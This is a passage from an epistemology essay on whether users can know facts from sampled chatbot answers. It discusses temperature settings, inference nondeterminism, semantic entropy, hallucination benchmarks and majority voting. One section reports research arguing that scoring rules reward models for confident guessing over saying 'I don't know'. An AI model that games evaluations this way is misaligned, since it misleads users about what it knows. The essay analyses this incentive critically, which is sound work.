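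This is a theory of when a belief is justified, not a complete theory of knowledge. But Smith notes that it has the same structure as safety, with normal worlds in place of close ones. It also explains why someone with a lottery ticket isn't justified in believing it will lose, because a win would be a normal outcome.

Normic support does better than safety with the stranger lotteries. On Lottie's evidence, a win would need no special explanation, so the swollen ball makes no difference to whether she is justified. The same goes for Annie, however long the fungus takes to grow. The woman at the chute does have normic support, because if the bag didn't arrive, something must have stopped it. The falling marble is less clear, because although everyone would be astonished if it passed through the floor, if that really was a quantum event, there might be no explanation beyond its small chance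 of happening.

A model that answered "Sydney" would be working as its developers intended, though most users would think the answer called for an explanation, such as a bug or a misunderstanding, much as they would if a teacher gave it. We could explain why "Sydney" had some probability, since people often make that mistake in writing, but not why it came up on this run and not on another, except by saying that it happened to be drawn. On this view, the error is like Joe's having the ticket, and the user's belief about Canberra lacks normic support. The argument is strongest for users who know that the answer is a random draw. For those who have never heard of sampling, it depends on whether what is normal is fixed by how models actually work or by what these users can reasonably expect of them.

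The table shows which conditions each of five true beliefs meets. Here, weak safety requires truth in nearly all close worlds, and sensitivity leaves out Nozick's second condition.

| Belief | Strong safety | Weak safety | Sensitivity | Normic support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ticket has lost, from the odds | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| The ticket has lost, from the newspaper | Passes if misprints are remote | Passes | Passes | Passes |
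| The rubbish will reach the basement | Fails if a snag is close | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Canberra is the capital, from a sampled answer | Fails if a rare draw is close | Passes | Passes | Fails if a bad draw is normal |
| Mount Bartle Frere is 1,611 metres high, from a sampled answer | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |

Normic support gives the same verdict as strong safety on the user who asks about the capital, if a bad draw counts as normal and a rare draw counts as close. It also gives a reason, which the argument from the random draw lacked, to treat the model differently from a teacher who says "Sydney" by mistake equally often, because a teacher's slip usually has an explanation, such as tiredness or distraction, and a bad draw has none.

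How much this helps depends on what causes slips. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio imagine that Suzy's mistakes come from a random lottery in her brain. If a teacher's slips came about in the same way, they would need no more explanation than the model's, and a pupil would be no better placed than the chatbot's user. But it would be odd if neuroscientists had to establish what causes teachers' slips before we could say whether pupils had learned the capital of Australia at school.

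## Does setting the temperature to zero help?

If the random draw causes the trouble, the obvious remedy is to stop drawing. Greedy decoding does this by taking the most probable token at every step. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, a paper that argues against making language models deterministic, write the rule as:

y_t = argmax_w p(w | x, y_<t)

Here x is the prompt, y_<t is the text produced so far, and argmax selects the token w with the highest probability. With exact arithmetic, the same prompt would give the same text on every run. The old OpenAI model would always put Mount Bartle Frere at 1,611 metres and never give the outdated figure.

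Top-p truncation, which discards the less probable tokens before the draw, can have the same effect at any temperature. In the mountain example, a top-p of 0.7 leaves only "611", because its probability of 0.7529 already exceeds 0.7, so the program can draw only that token.

The model's logits are the same as before, so it has no new information about the mountain, and a tiny change in the setting can bring the false answer back. At a top-p of 0.75, "611" is still the only candidate. At 0.76, the probability of "611" falls just short of the cutoff, so "622" becomes a candidate again and the model prints it in about 24% of runs. Under a strict safety condition, a user at 0.75 might know the height while a user at 0.76 could not, though both read the same words and neither has seen the setting.

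A change of setting could let users know what the model says when they couldn't before, even if they never hear about the change, provided that it really fixes the problem. In the same way, someone who repairs a clock lets everyone who later looks at it learn the time.

### Fewer errors, but fixed ones

Setting the temperature to zero makes answers more accurate when the more probable answer is usually the true one. Suppose a model faces 100 questions like the one about the mountain, and for each it gives one answer a probability of 75% and another 25%. The more probable answer is true for 75 of the questions, and the other is true for the remaining 25. A user who sets the temperature to zero gets 75 true answers, while a user who samples gets 62.5 on average (75 × 0.75 + 25 × 0.25).

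The other 25 answers are now false on every run, so asking again doesn't reveal the error. With Simmons's sentence about a bank account in the prompt, greedy decoding would have made GPT-4o print the outdated height every time. A user who sampled several answers would probably have seen both heights and become suspicious. Part of Joshi and colleagues' case against deterministic models is that a single fixed output hides the other answers the model might have given.

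The stopped clock differs from this case, though, because the correct time changes while the mountain stays the same height. A user who gets "1,611 metres" from greedy decoding will get it again tomorrow, and it will still be true. The belief is safe if the only errors that count are false answers to this exact prompt.

But this user did nothing different from the users who got the 25 false answers. They all trusted the same model at the same setting, and none of them could see the probabilities. Hirvelä's extra requirement, that the method must generally produce true beliefs, helps somewhat here. A method that is right about 75 questions in 100 hardly meets it, while one that is right about nearly every capital city does.

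Setting the temperature to zero therefore helps most where the user least needed help. It removes the one run in a thousand that answers "Sydney", which was the only basis for the random-draw argument against the belief about Canberra. A defender of strong safety who counts that rare draw as a close possibility must then say that a user can know the capital at temperature zero but not at temperature 1. Anyone who finds this hard to believe has a reason to doubt that such a rare draw was a close possibility.

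### Other wordings, conversations and models

Greedy decoding removes only the variation that comes from sampling. The model could still easily have given a different answer if, for instance, the user had worded the question differently. Counting each wording as a separate basis would be arbitrary, because people don't usually choose their words to get a true answer, and the choice doesn't explain why they got one.

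Joshi and colleagues report that models which look perfectly reliable on a standard prompt fail a substantial share of the time when the prompt is paraphrased, reordered or slightly garbled. The inconsistent birth dates that Jacomy and Borra found also came from rewording, at temperatures at or near zero. Setting the temperature to zero can even magnify the effect. If a new wording lowers the probability of the true answer from 51% to 49% and raises that of a false one from 49% to 51%, a user who samples will hardly notice, but at temperature zero the answer will change from always true to always false.

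Earlier parts of a conversation also matter. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) studied 12 models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, a range that excludes the largest models. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal signals, to estimate how strongly a model treats a statement, P, as true. They then put other statements that the model did not reject before P, in the form "Given x, P", and counted how often the estimate for P stayed above a threshold. The typical model's average was 88% for statements about where cities are and 71% for statements about what medicines treat.

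They also challenged the models repeatedly in conversation. Among statements that had started with similar estimates, those that scored lower on the first test moved more in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject. Two answers can therefore look equally secure when a user asks each question on its own, even with greedy decoding, although one would change much sooner in a longer conversation.

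The model itself may change from one day to the next. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists the model name "chat-latest", which always points to a recent ChatGPT model. After introducing the name in May 2026, the company replaced the model behind it in June, August and October. Someone who asked a question the evening before one of these changes could easily have asked a day later and got the new model's answer.

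These possibilities threaten a belief only if they lead to a false answer. An ordinary rewording or update is unlikely to make a good model name Sydney as Australia's capital, but any of these possibilities might make it give the wrong height for a mountain if websites disagree about the figure.

### A thousand runs at temperature zero

In practice, a model often gives different texts for the same prompt even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports that Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, produced 80 different texts when given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. Each text was 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

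All 1,000 runs produced the same first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. They diverged at the next token, where 992 runs gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can affect the total. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that the order varies because the many cores on a graphics chip finish unpredictably, since repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one gave exactly the same result every time.

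A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size varies with how busy the server is. The software divides up its sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the rounding and shifts the logits slightly. The server would give the same output if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but users can't control what everyone else is asking.

Such small shifts matter only when two tokens are almost tied. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a model continues a recipe that lists "sugar, flour, and", giving "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A slight difference in rounding can reverse their order, and all the text that follows may then differ. The two heights of Mount Bartle Frere are not close to tied, since one is about three times as probable as the other, and "Canberra" has an even larger lead.

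In the Feynman experiment, the researchers counted different texts, not errors, and both versions of the birthplace are true because Queens is part of New York City. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model at temperature zero is close to giving false answers. Joshi and colleagues cite more worrying evidence from Atil and colleagues, in which accuracy on the same set of questions varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero. Joshi and colleagues add, however, that final answers are often much more stable than the wording around them.

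Small rounding differences especially affect models that reason before answering. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 paper, found that changing the batch size, the number of graphics chips or their version could change a model's responses under greedy decoding. In reasoning models, a rounding difference in an early token could change all the reasoning that followed and affect the accuracy of the result. A user may see no sign in the final answer that it depended on a near tie between possible tokens hundreds of tokens earlier.

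When that happens, error is a close possibility on almost any account of closeness, because the false answer would have appeared if a few strangers had sent their questions a second earlier. The user's belief can therefore be unsafe even without a random draw.

Engineers can remove this variation. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 runs then produced identical text. The fix makes generation slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 with the best version of the fix. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, built on this work. The fix guarantees the same answer every time, even if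 that answer is false.

### Seeds and lottery machines

Ordinary sampling may not be truly random either. Programs usually sample with a pseudorandom generator, a formula that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same sequence. If the seed and the probabilities are fixed, every token is fixed too, so a run that produced "Canberra" could not have produced "Sydney".

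Strictly speaking, this makes the argument from the random draw unsound as it stands. Its third premise describes a world in which the model draws the false answer "with everything before the draw unchanged". With a pseudorandom generator there is no such world, because the seed would have to be different for the model to draw a different answer.

The problem is easy to fix, because close worlds can have slightly different pasts, as in the case of the shoes under red lights. The program could easily have started from another seed. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, a guide for developers, lists a random seed as the default, so a user who sends the same question again will normally get a different seed.

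Lottery machines support the same conclusion. The balls' starting positions and the way the machine pushes them may fully determine the result. If physicists proved this, nobody would conclude that losing ticket holders had known from the odds that they had lost. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio's principle links close worlds to objective chance, and on some views a deterministic lottery leaves no chance of any result but the actual one. But under this principle a chance of error is enough to make error close, which doesn't imply that error can be close only when there is such a chance.

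Developers can also make answers repeatable by fixing the seed. Suppose a company always uses seed 5, and with that seed the old OpenAI model happens to answer "1,611 metres". Every customer who types the same prompt will get the right height, barring differences in rounding. Google Cloud promises only its "best effort" to repeat a response when the seed is fixed. Even if the answer always repeats, the customers still seem to be relying on a lucky draw, which the company made once for all of them. Greedy decoding is better than a fixed seed because it selects the answer with the most support in the model, which is more likely to be true. If greedy decoding gives users knowledge, that must be the reason, because a fixed seed is just as repeatable.

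### Who can change the settings?

Developers are losing the option to set the temperature on the leading models. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it told developers that the model does not support custom values for temperature or top-p. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave both settings out and warns that some values return an error. Google began to ignore the two settings with Gemini 3.6 Flash and said that later generations would reject them. Its Google Cloud guide for moving to Gemini 4 tells developers to remove them.

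The restriction is not new, and other companies impose it too. A developer quoted in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, tried a temperature of 0.1 and got an error message that the model accepted only 1. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, fixes both temperature and top-p for its model Kimi K2.6, with top-p at 0.95.

Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* strongly recommends a temperature of 1.0 because the company tuned the model's reasoning for that value, and lower values may make it loop or perform worse. A model that repeats its answers exactly but reasons badly could leave its users further from knowledge than one that samples its answers.

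People who run open-weight models on their own computers can still choose greedy decoding, as Thinking Machines Lab did, but people who use GPT-6 Astra cannot. OpenAI also no longer lets developers see that model's token probabilities, so they cannot repeat Simmons's inspection to find out whether an answer was as secure as "Canberra" or as doubtful as "611".

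## How often another run gives a different answer

Developers who can't see a model's token probabilities can still run the same prompt many times and count the answers, as Simmons did with GPT-4o. Counting is easy when every answer is a single number but harder when the wording can vary, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different texts that give the same answer.

### Grouping answers by meaning

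Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, counted meanings instead of texts. Their program samples ten answers to a question at temperature 1. Another language model compares the answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other. The program then computes the semantic entropy, a measure of how widely the answers spread across the groups:

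SE = −Σ_c P(c) ln P(c)

Here P(c) is the total probability of the answers in group c, ln is the natural logarithm, and the sum is over all groups. If the provider hides the token probabilities, the share of sampled answers in each group can replace P(c) and works about as well. Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, an even split between two meanings gives 0.69, and ten different meanings give 2.30. With the probabilities from the earlier examples, the semantic entropy is about 0.55 for the height of Mount Bartle Frere and 0.008 for the capital of Australia.

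Farquhar and colleagues wanted to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning they depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model is asked which protein the drug sotorasib targets. On some runs it names the right variant, KRAS G12C, and on others it names the wrong one, KRAS G12D.

By this definition a confabulation is always false, so a user who happens to read "G12C" has not received one. But that user depended on the random draw just as much as the user who read "G12D". A later paper, *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, covers both users by defining confabulation as answering without enough knowledge to support the answer, which makes a model's answers arbitrary or inconsistent from run to run.

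Farquhar and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, the life sciences, real Google searches and arithmetic problems. They withheld the background passages that came with some of the questions, because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them. For each question they also sampled one answer at a temperature of 0.1, treated it as the model's best answer, and checked whether it was right. They then measured how well semantic entropy predicted the mistakes.

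When one question that a model got right was compared with one it got wrong, semantic entropy was higher for the wrong one 79% of the time, averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set. Guessing would identify the wrong one half the time. Entropy computed from the exact wording identified it 69% of the time, and asking the model whether its own answer was true did so about as often. After LLaMA 2 answered a question about what the protein STARD10 does, three further runs gave three unrelated functions. When the question was which country has fado as its national music, every run gave Portugal.

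Farquhar and colleagues conclude that confabulations are one of the main kinds of error. This is a problem for a user who trusts answers to hard questions, since many of the true answers could easily have been false. But the models they tested are old and small by current standards, and they chose conditions that would produce mistakes, so we can't infer from their results how often a current model contradicts itself on the questions people usually ask.

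High semantic entropy also doesn't always mean that another run is likely to give a false answer. The model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes gave the full date, 1 October 1998, and sometimes only the year. The program put these answers in different groups and flagged a confabulation, though both were true. A safety theorist should ask how often another run would give a false answer, rather than merely a different one.

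Low entropy across ten runs also doesn't rule out a rare error. Even for the mountain, the old OpenAI model would give the right height ten times in a row about 6% of the time. For the capital, a user would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing "Sydney" at least once. A handful of reruns will usually reveal an answer that varies as much as the mountain's height, but can't distinguish an error rate of one in a thousand from zero. The disagreement among safety theorists is about these small rates.

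### Why models guess

An obvious explanation for varying answers is that the model lacks the information it needs. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three runs produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since the birthday is in autumn.

They explain such errors by comparing two tasks, producing a true statement and recognising one. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are false ones picked at random. Anyone can use a language model to take this test, by marking a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

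err ≥ 2 · err_IIV − |V| / |E| − δ

where err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_IIV is the share of the test it gets wrong ("IIV" stands for "Is it valid?"). |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements. For a birthday there are 364 false dates for each true one, so their ratio is small. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training text, and they argue that it is usually small after the first stage of training. A model that misjudges 10% of the test will therefore produce false statements at least about 20% of the time.

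Birthdays are hard to recognise because they follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's the way it can learn to spell unfamiliar words from familiar ones. According to Kalai and colleagues, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, we should expect a model at this stage to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Similarly, if a birdwatcher has seen many of the species on their list only once, there are probably many others they haven't seen at all.

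Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess at a birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has no chance. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above one half.

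Abstaining affects the user's knowledge as well as the model's score. Suppose one model answers an obscure question correctly on 30% of runs and falsely on the other 70%, while another answers correctly on 30% and otherwise answers "I don't know". A user who gets the right answer from the first model has been lucky, because another run could easily have given them a false one. A user who gets it from the second could easily have ended up with no answer, but not with a false one. On those other runs the user would form no belief, which doesn't make their actual belief unsafe. So only the second model could give its users safe beliefs about this question, although both are right equally often.

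### What a hallucination rate counts

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a benchmark that does penalise wrong guesses. They work for Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and their questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current version, defines the benchmark's hallucination rate as follows:

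hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The rate covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly. It is the share of those on which the model gave a wrong answer, instead of a partly right one or none. In October 2026 the rate was 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

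GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate of 59% is the share of false answers among the questions it failed to answer correctly, not among all questions. A model that answered 2,999 questions correctly and guessed wrongly at one more would have a hallucination rate of 100%. The share of all questions that a model answers falsely is its hallucination rate multiplied by the share it failed to answer correctly. For Gemini 4 Carbon, which answered 58% of questions correctly, this is 0.11 × 0.42, or about 5%.

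For each of the other models below, Artificial Analysis published two of the first three figures in the row. The rest can be calculated from those, because the benchmark's net score is roughly the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. The last column ignores partly right answers.

| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Net score | False, as a share of all questions | False, as a share of answers given |
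|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 57% | 67 | 12% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 50% | 48 | 17% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 54 | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 46 | 2% | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Claude Opus 5.5 but gives fewer false answers, because there are fewer questions it can't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Argon answers the fewest questions correctly of the four models, but it is the least likely to mislead a user who believes every answer it gives.

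Even the last column doesn't measure the chance that an answer to an ordinary question is false. Artificial Analysis removed the questions that nearly every model could answer, so the remaining ones are hard. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, it also runs the test without web search or other tools, which many chatbots now use.

More importantly for the argument from the random draw, the benchmark tests each model only once on each of its 3,000 questions. Suppose one model gives the same false answers to 12% of the questions on every run and is always right about the rest, while another has a 12% chance of giving a false answer to any question. Their scores would be about the same, but a user who gets a true answer from the first model would have got a true answer on any run, whereas a user who gets one from the second could fairly easily have ended up with a false belief. A single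 run can't show which of the two the real models resemble, so someone would have to ask them the same questions many times to find out.

### Taking a vote

Users can also rerun a question to get a better answer. They might ask it several times in separate conversations and believe whichever answer comes up most often. If only two answers are possible and each run gives the right one with probability p, the chance that the right answer wins a vote of n runs, where n is odd, is

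P = Σ_{k > n/2} C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n runs are right. With p = 0.9, three runs give 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or 0.972, and five runs give 0.991. The chance of error falls from one in ten to less than one in a hundred.

If the right answer has a probability of only 0.4, though, and a single wrong answer has the other 0.6, a majority vote over five runs gives the right answer only 31.7% of the time, less often than a single run would. More runs lower that figure further, because the vote tends towards the model's most probable answer. For short answers, greedy decoding would have produced that same answer, so users who can't change a model's temperature can approximate temperature zero by voting, but they need several runs to do it.

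It also matters whether the wrong answers agree. Suppose the right answer again has a probability of 0.4, but the other 0.6 is split equally among six wrong answers. The right answer then wins outright in about 51% of five-run votes, and with enough runs it almost always wins. Voting therefore works well when the errors are scattered, provided the right answer is more likely than any single wrong one, and badly when many runs make the same mistake.

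A user who runs the model five times and believes the majority answer has a different basis for belief from one who relies on a single run. One false run does no harm, and the belief is unsafe only if the user could easily have got a false majority. But does voting make the belief safer, or does it only make false answers less frequent?

By Pritchard's measure, how far a majority vote puts the user from a false belief depends on the margin. Reversing a unanimous vote of five would take three different draws instead of one, but reversing a vote of three to two would still take only one. The lotteries in which a win would take many changes already gave us reason to doubt that this kind of distance matters, and even after a unanimous vote, only chance kept the user from a false majority. Voting therefore doesn't remove the problem if the original belief failed to be knowledge because a draw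 could have made it false. But if it failed because draws made it false too often, as weak safety implies, voting could give the user knowledge that a single answer couldn't.

Voting across several runs can help because one run may succeed where another fails. It helps much less when the model has a flaw that makes the same error likely in every run, because the answers are sampled independently but from the same probabilities.

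A vote lets the user see whether the runs disagree, which a single answer can't. Suppose p is 0.9 and five runs split three to two. The odds that the majority is right are then p³(1 − p)² to p²(1 − p)³, which simplifies to p to 1 − p, or 9 to 1, the same as for a single run. If all five runs agree, the odds are 9⁵ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1. So a sensible user would withhold belief when the runs disagree, even though this means going without an answer about 41% of the time.

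Withholding belief helps for the same reason that a model's abstaining does, because most of the unlucky draws then lead to no belief instead of a false one. Farquhar and colleagues found that refusing to answer the questions with the highest semantic entropy made models more accurate on the rest. The only false beliefs that remain come from errors on which all the runs agree. Such agreement is very unlikely when the model's guesses are scattered, but it can easily happen when the model has learned a mistake.

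### The same mistake on every run

Farquhar and colleagues exclude consistent mistakes from their definition of confabulation. A model may be consistently wrong because its training text contained a common misconception, or because it reasons badly in a systematic way. If every website still gave the outdated height for Mount Bartle Frere, a model trained on them would print "1,622 metres" on nearly every run. The semantic entropy would be close to zero, and a majority vote across runs would select the wrong height.

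Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten separate runs it answered "2" or "3" every time. The right answer is 1. Two other models did no better, with answers as high as 7. These tests date from May 2025, so they are weak evidence about current models, but they show why inconsistency and error should be measured separately. DeepSeek-V3's answers varied between runs but were all wrong, so a vote among them could only have picked a wrong number. Kalai and colleagues attribute this kind of error to a poor model of the task, whereas models get birthdays wrong because there is no pattern to learn.

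Resampling can't reveal a mistake that the model repeats on every run. Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions. It is right on every run for 900 of them and gives the same wrong answer on every run for 60. For the other 40, it is as likely to give a wrong answer as the right one. A user who asks each question once will get 80 false answers on average, or 8%. A user who asks each question five times and believes only unanimous answers will accept about 962 answers, of which about 61 are false. The error rate falls only to 6.4%, because 60 of the wrong answers are the same on every run.

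These numbers are invented, and the real proportions matter a great deal. The experiments on semantic entropy suggest that older models often made mistakes that varied from run to run. But we can't tell from the 79% figure how many of their other mistakes stayed the same, because some of the missed errors may be due to faulty grouping of the answers. The balance may also have shifted since. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which later stages of training reduced hallucinations, including common misconceptions.

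Disagreement between runs is much better evidence than agreement. If a model gives incompatible answers to the same question, at least one of them is false, and a user who relied on a single run could easily have believed a false one. If the answers agree, the user learns that random sampling probably made no difference, but not that the answer is true.

### Which questions are like a lottery

Of the questions discussed here, the one about an obscure person's birthday is most like a fair lottery, in which every ticket has the same chance of winning. If the model was not trained on the date, or kept no trace of it, the true date has no advantage over the other 364. A user who reads the right date has in effect picked a winning ticket, and no plausible theory would count their belief as knowledge. Their position is worse than that of someone who believes a given lottery ticket will lose, since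 that belief is at least very likely to be true.

The height of Mount Bartle Frere is a milder case. The model is more likely to give the correct figure, because surveyors measured the mountain and many websites copied the result. But the outdated figure has the same kind of support, so some runs give it instead. When published sources conflict like this, a few reruns will usually reveal the disagreement.

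The question about the capital of Australia is different because the right answer dominates, and it dominates because people who knew the capital wrote it down many thousands of times. There is still a small chance that a run gives a wrong answer, but this makes the question resemble a lottery only for someone who thinks that any such chance makes error a close possibility. The question of which country has fado as its national music is probably similar.

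A mistake that the model repeats on every run is like a misprint in every copy of an encyclopaedia. A reader who checks a second copy will find the same error.

These differences seem to depend partly on the question, not just on the model. Dies and colleagues tested 12 models and found that, after allowing for how strongly each model accepted a statement, the same statements tended to hold up unusually well or badly alongside other claims across models. The correlation between two models was typically only 0.23 to 0.31, and the test did not involve reruns. Still, a user who can't see any probabilities can get some idea of how much an answer will vary by considering, before asking, whether many people would have had reason to write the fact down and whether they would have written the same thing.

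## Can a user check an answer without already having it?

Rerunning a question can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time, so a careful user needs independent evidence. Pritchard accepts that people can gain knowledge with a chatbot's help when they have such evidence. But this seems to create a dilemma. If the evidence already shows that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the user didn't need to ask the model. If it doesn't, the user is relying on the model for whatever the evidence leaves open, and another sampled answer might have been wrong about that.

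The dilemma is worst for people who know little about the subject. An Australian can dismiss "Sydney" at once but already knows that the capital is Canberra. A visitor who doesn't know the capital may have no way to tell that "Sydney" is wrong.

### Judging a source without expertise

Readers who can't assess a claim can sometimes assess its source. In *On trusting chatbots* (2025), P.D. Magnus considers five ways people judge claims they find online. They ask whether the source is an authority, whether it sounds like an expert, whether it is right about things they already know, whether the claim is plausible, and whether other sources agree. Magnus argues that none of these works well for chatbots, but does not claim to prove that nobody can ever trust one.

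Sounding like a physicist is a useful sign of expertise in people, because they usually learn the language of physics while learning some physics. A language model can write like a physicist whether or not the content is right. Physicists can ignore the style and judge the content, but other readers lose one of the few signs they could use to judge an answer.

Plausibility can help a user reject an answer but not confirm it. Magnus asked ChatGPT about the "James–Rudner–Douglas thesis", a term from the philosophy of science, and in one exchange it named William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis as the people behind it. Anyone can tell from the thesis's name that this is wrong. But if ChatGPT had named the right three people and then misdescribed their thesis, a newcomer would not have noticed the error. Magnus adds that people usually indicate when they are only guessing, but a chatbot does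 not.

The ChatGPT example dates from 2023, and the last point is less true of some current models. Artificial Analysis found, for example, that Gemini 4 Argon seldom guesses when it doesn't know the answer. When such a model does answer, that is some evidence that the answer is true. But a user has to know which models behave this way, and can't learn this from a single reply.

### Filtering out false answers

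Iizuka is more hopeful, and takes up a suggestion by the philosopher Adam Carter that users can filter what a chatbot tells them. In his simple model, the chatbot gives a true answer with probability a. The user judges answers correctly with probability b, so they accept a true answer with probability b and a false one with probability 1 − b. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an accepted answer is true is

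P = ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

Suppose the proportion of answers that are true, a, is 0.6, and the probability that the user judges an answer correctly, b, is 0.9. Out of 100 answers, the user accepts 54 of the 60 true ones and 4 of the 40 false ones, so 54 of the 58 accepted answers are true, or 93%. If b is only 0.5, the user accepts 30 true answers and 20 false ones. Then 60% of the accepted answers are true, the same as if the user had accepted every answer.

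The calculation is easier to interpret as odds. The odds that an accepted answer is true are a/(1 − a) multiplied by b/(1 − b), which in the first case is 1.5 × 9, or 13.5 to 1. Now suppose the same user tries to find an obscure person's birthday without the model, by picking a date at random and judging whether it seems right. The odds start at 1 to 364, and multiplying by nine raises them only to about 1 to 40. The user's judgement is far too weak to find the birthday this way, but it can make the answers they accept from a model that is right 60% of the time much more reliable. The dilemma leaves out the fact that evidence too weak to produce an answer may still be good evidence about whether a proposed answer is true.

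If users can tell true answers from false ones because they already know the answer, b is 1 and the model adds nothing. If they judge by how the reply sounds, Magnus has given reasons to expect b to be close to one half. The same dilemma therefore arises about b. Iizuka also has doubts, because nobody knows whether chatbots give the same signs of falsehood as people do, and users who unconsciously treat a chatbot as a person may look for the wrong signs. He thinks only experiments can settle how well the filter works.

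The formula also assumes that users are equally good at recognising true and false answers. A model's false answers often sound right, so a user might accept 90% of the true answers and 70% of the false ones. If 60 out of 100 answers were true, they would accept 54 true answers and 28 false ones, and only 66% of their beliefs would be true. Filtering can also make a user less likely to be right. If someone thinks Sydney sounds more like a capital than Canberra, so that b is 0.3, their odds of being right about Australia's capital fall from 999 to 1 to about 428 to 1.

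Even the 93% in Iizuka's example leaves seven false beliefs in every hundred. That is too many for any plausible version of the safety condition, so a user needs a much better filter to gain knowledge.

### Answers that are easy to check

Some answers are hard to find but easy to confirm. Suppose a user asks for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 1,022,117. Someone who tried dividing by each prime in turn would fail 168 times before reaching 1,009. If a model suggests 1,009 and 1,013, the user can confirm the answer with one multiplication.

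The model found the numbers, but the user believes the result because they multiplied them. If a bad draw had produced 1,009 and 1,003 instead, the product would have been 1,012,027 and the user would have rejected it. A bad draw leads to no belief instead of a false one, so the user's belief in the correct factors is safe, even though they could not have found the factors themselves.

A much harder example comes from the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. It concerns maps built from polynomials that send each point in a space to another point. The Jacobian determinant is a quantity calculated from a map's derivatives, and if it is a non-zero constant, the map can be undone near any given point. The conjecture was that such a map can also be undone as a whole, which would be impossible if it sent two points to the same place. In July 2026 a mathematician working with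 the AI model Claude Fable announced this counterexample in three dimensions:

F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Readers can check part of this with school algebra: the last coordinate of the second point's image is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), calls the whole check "an extremely quick verification", but thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the counterexample with a proof-checking program on the day it was announced.

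Asking a model whether the conjecture was false would not have replaced the calculation. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026), a blogger describes asking Claude about the conjecture a couple of days after the discovery. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample and that the problem was still open.

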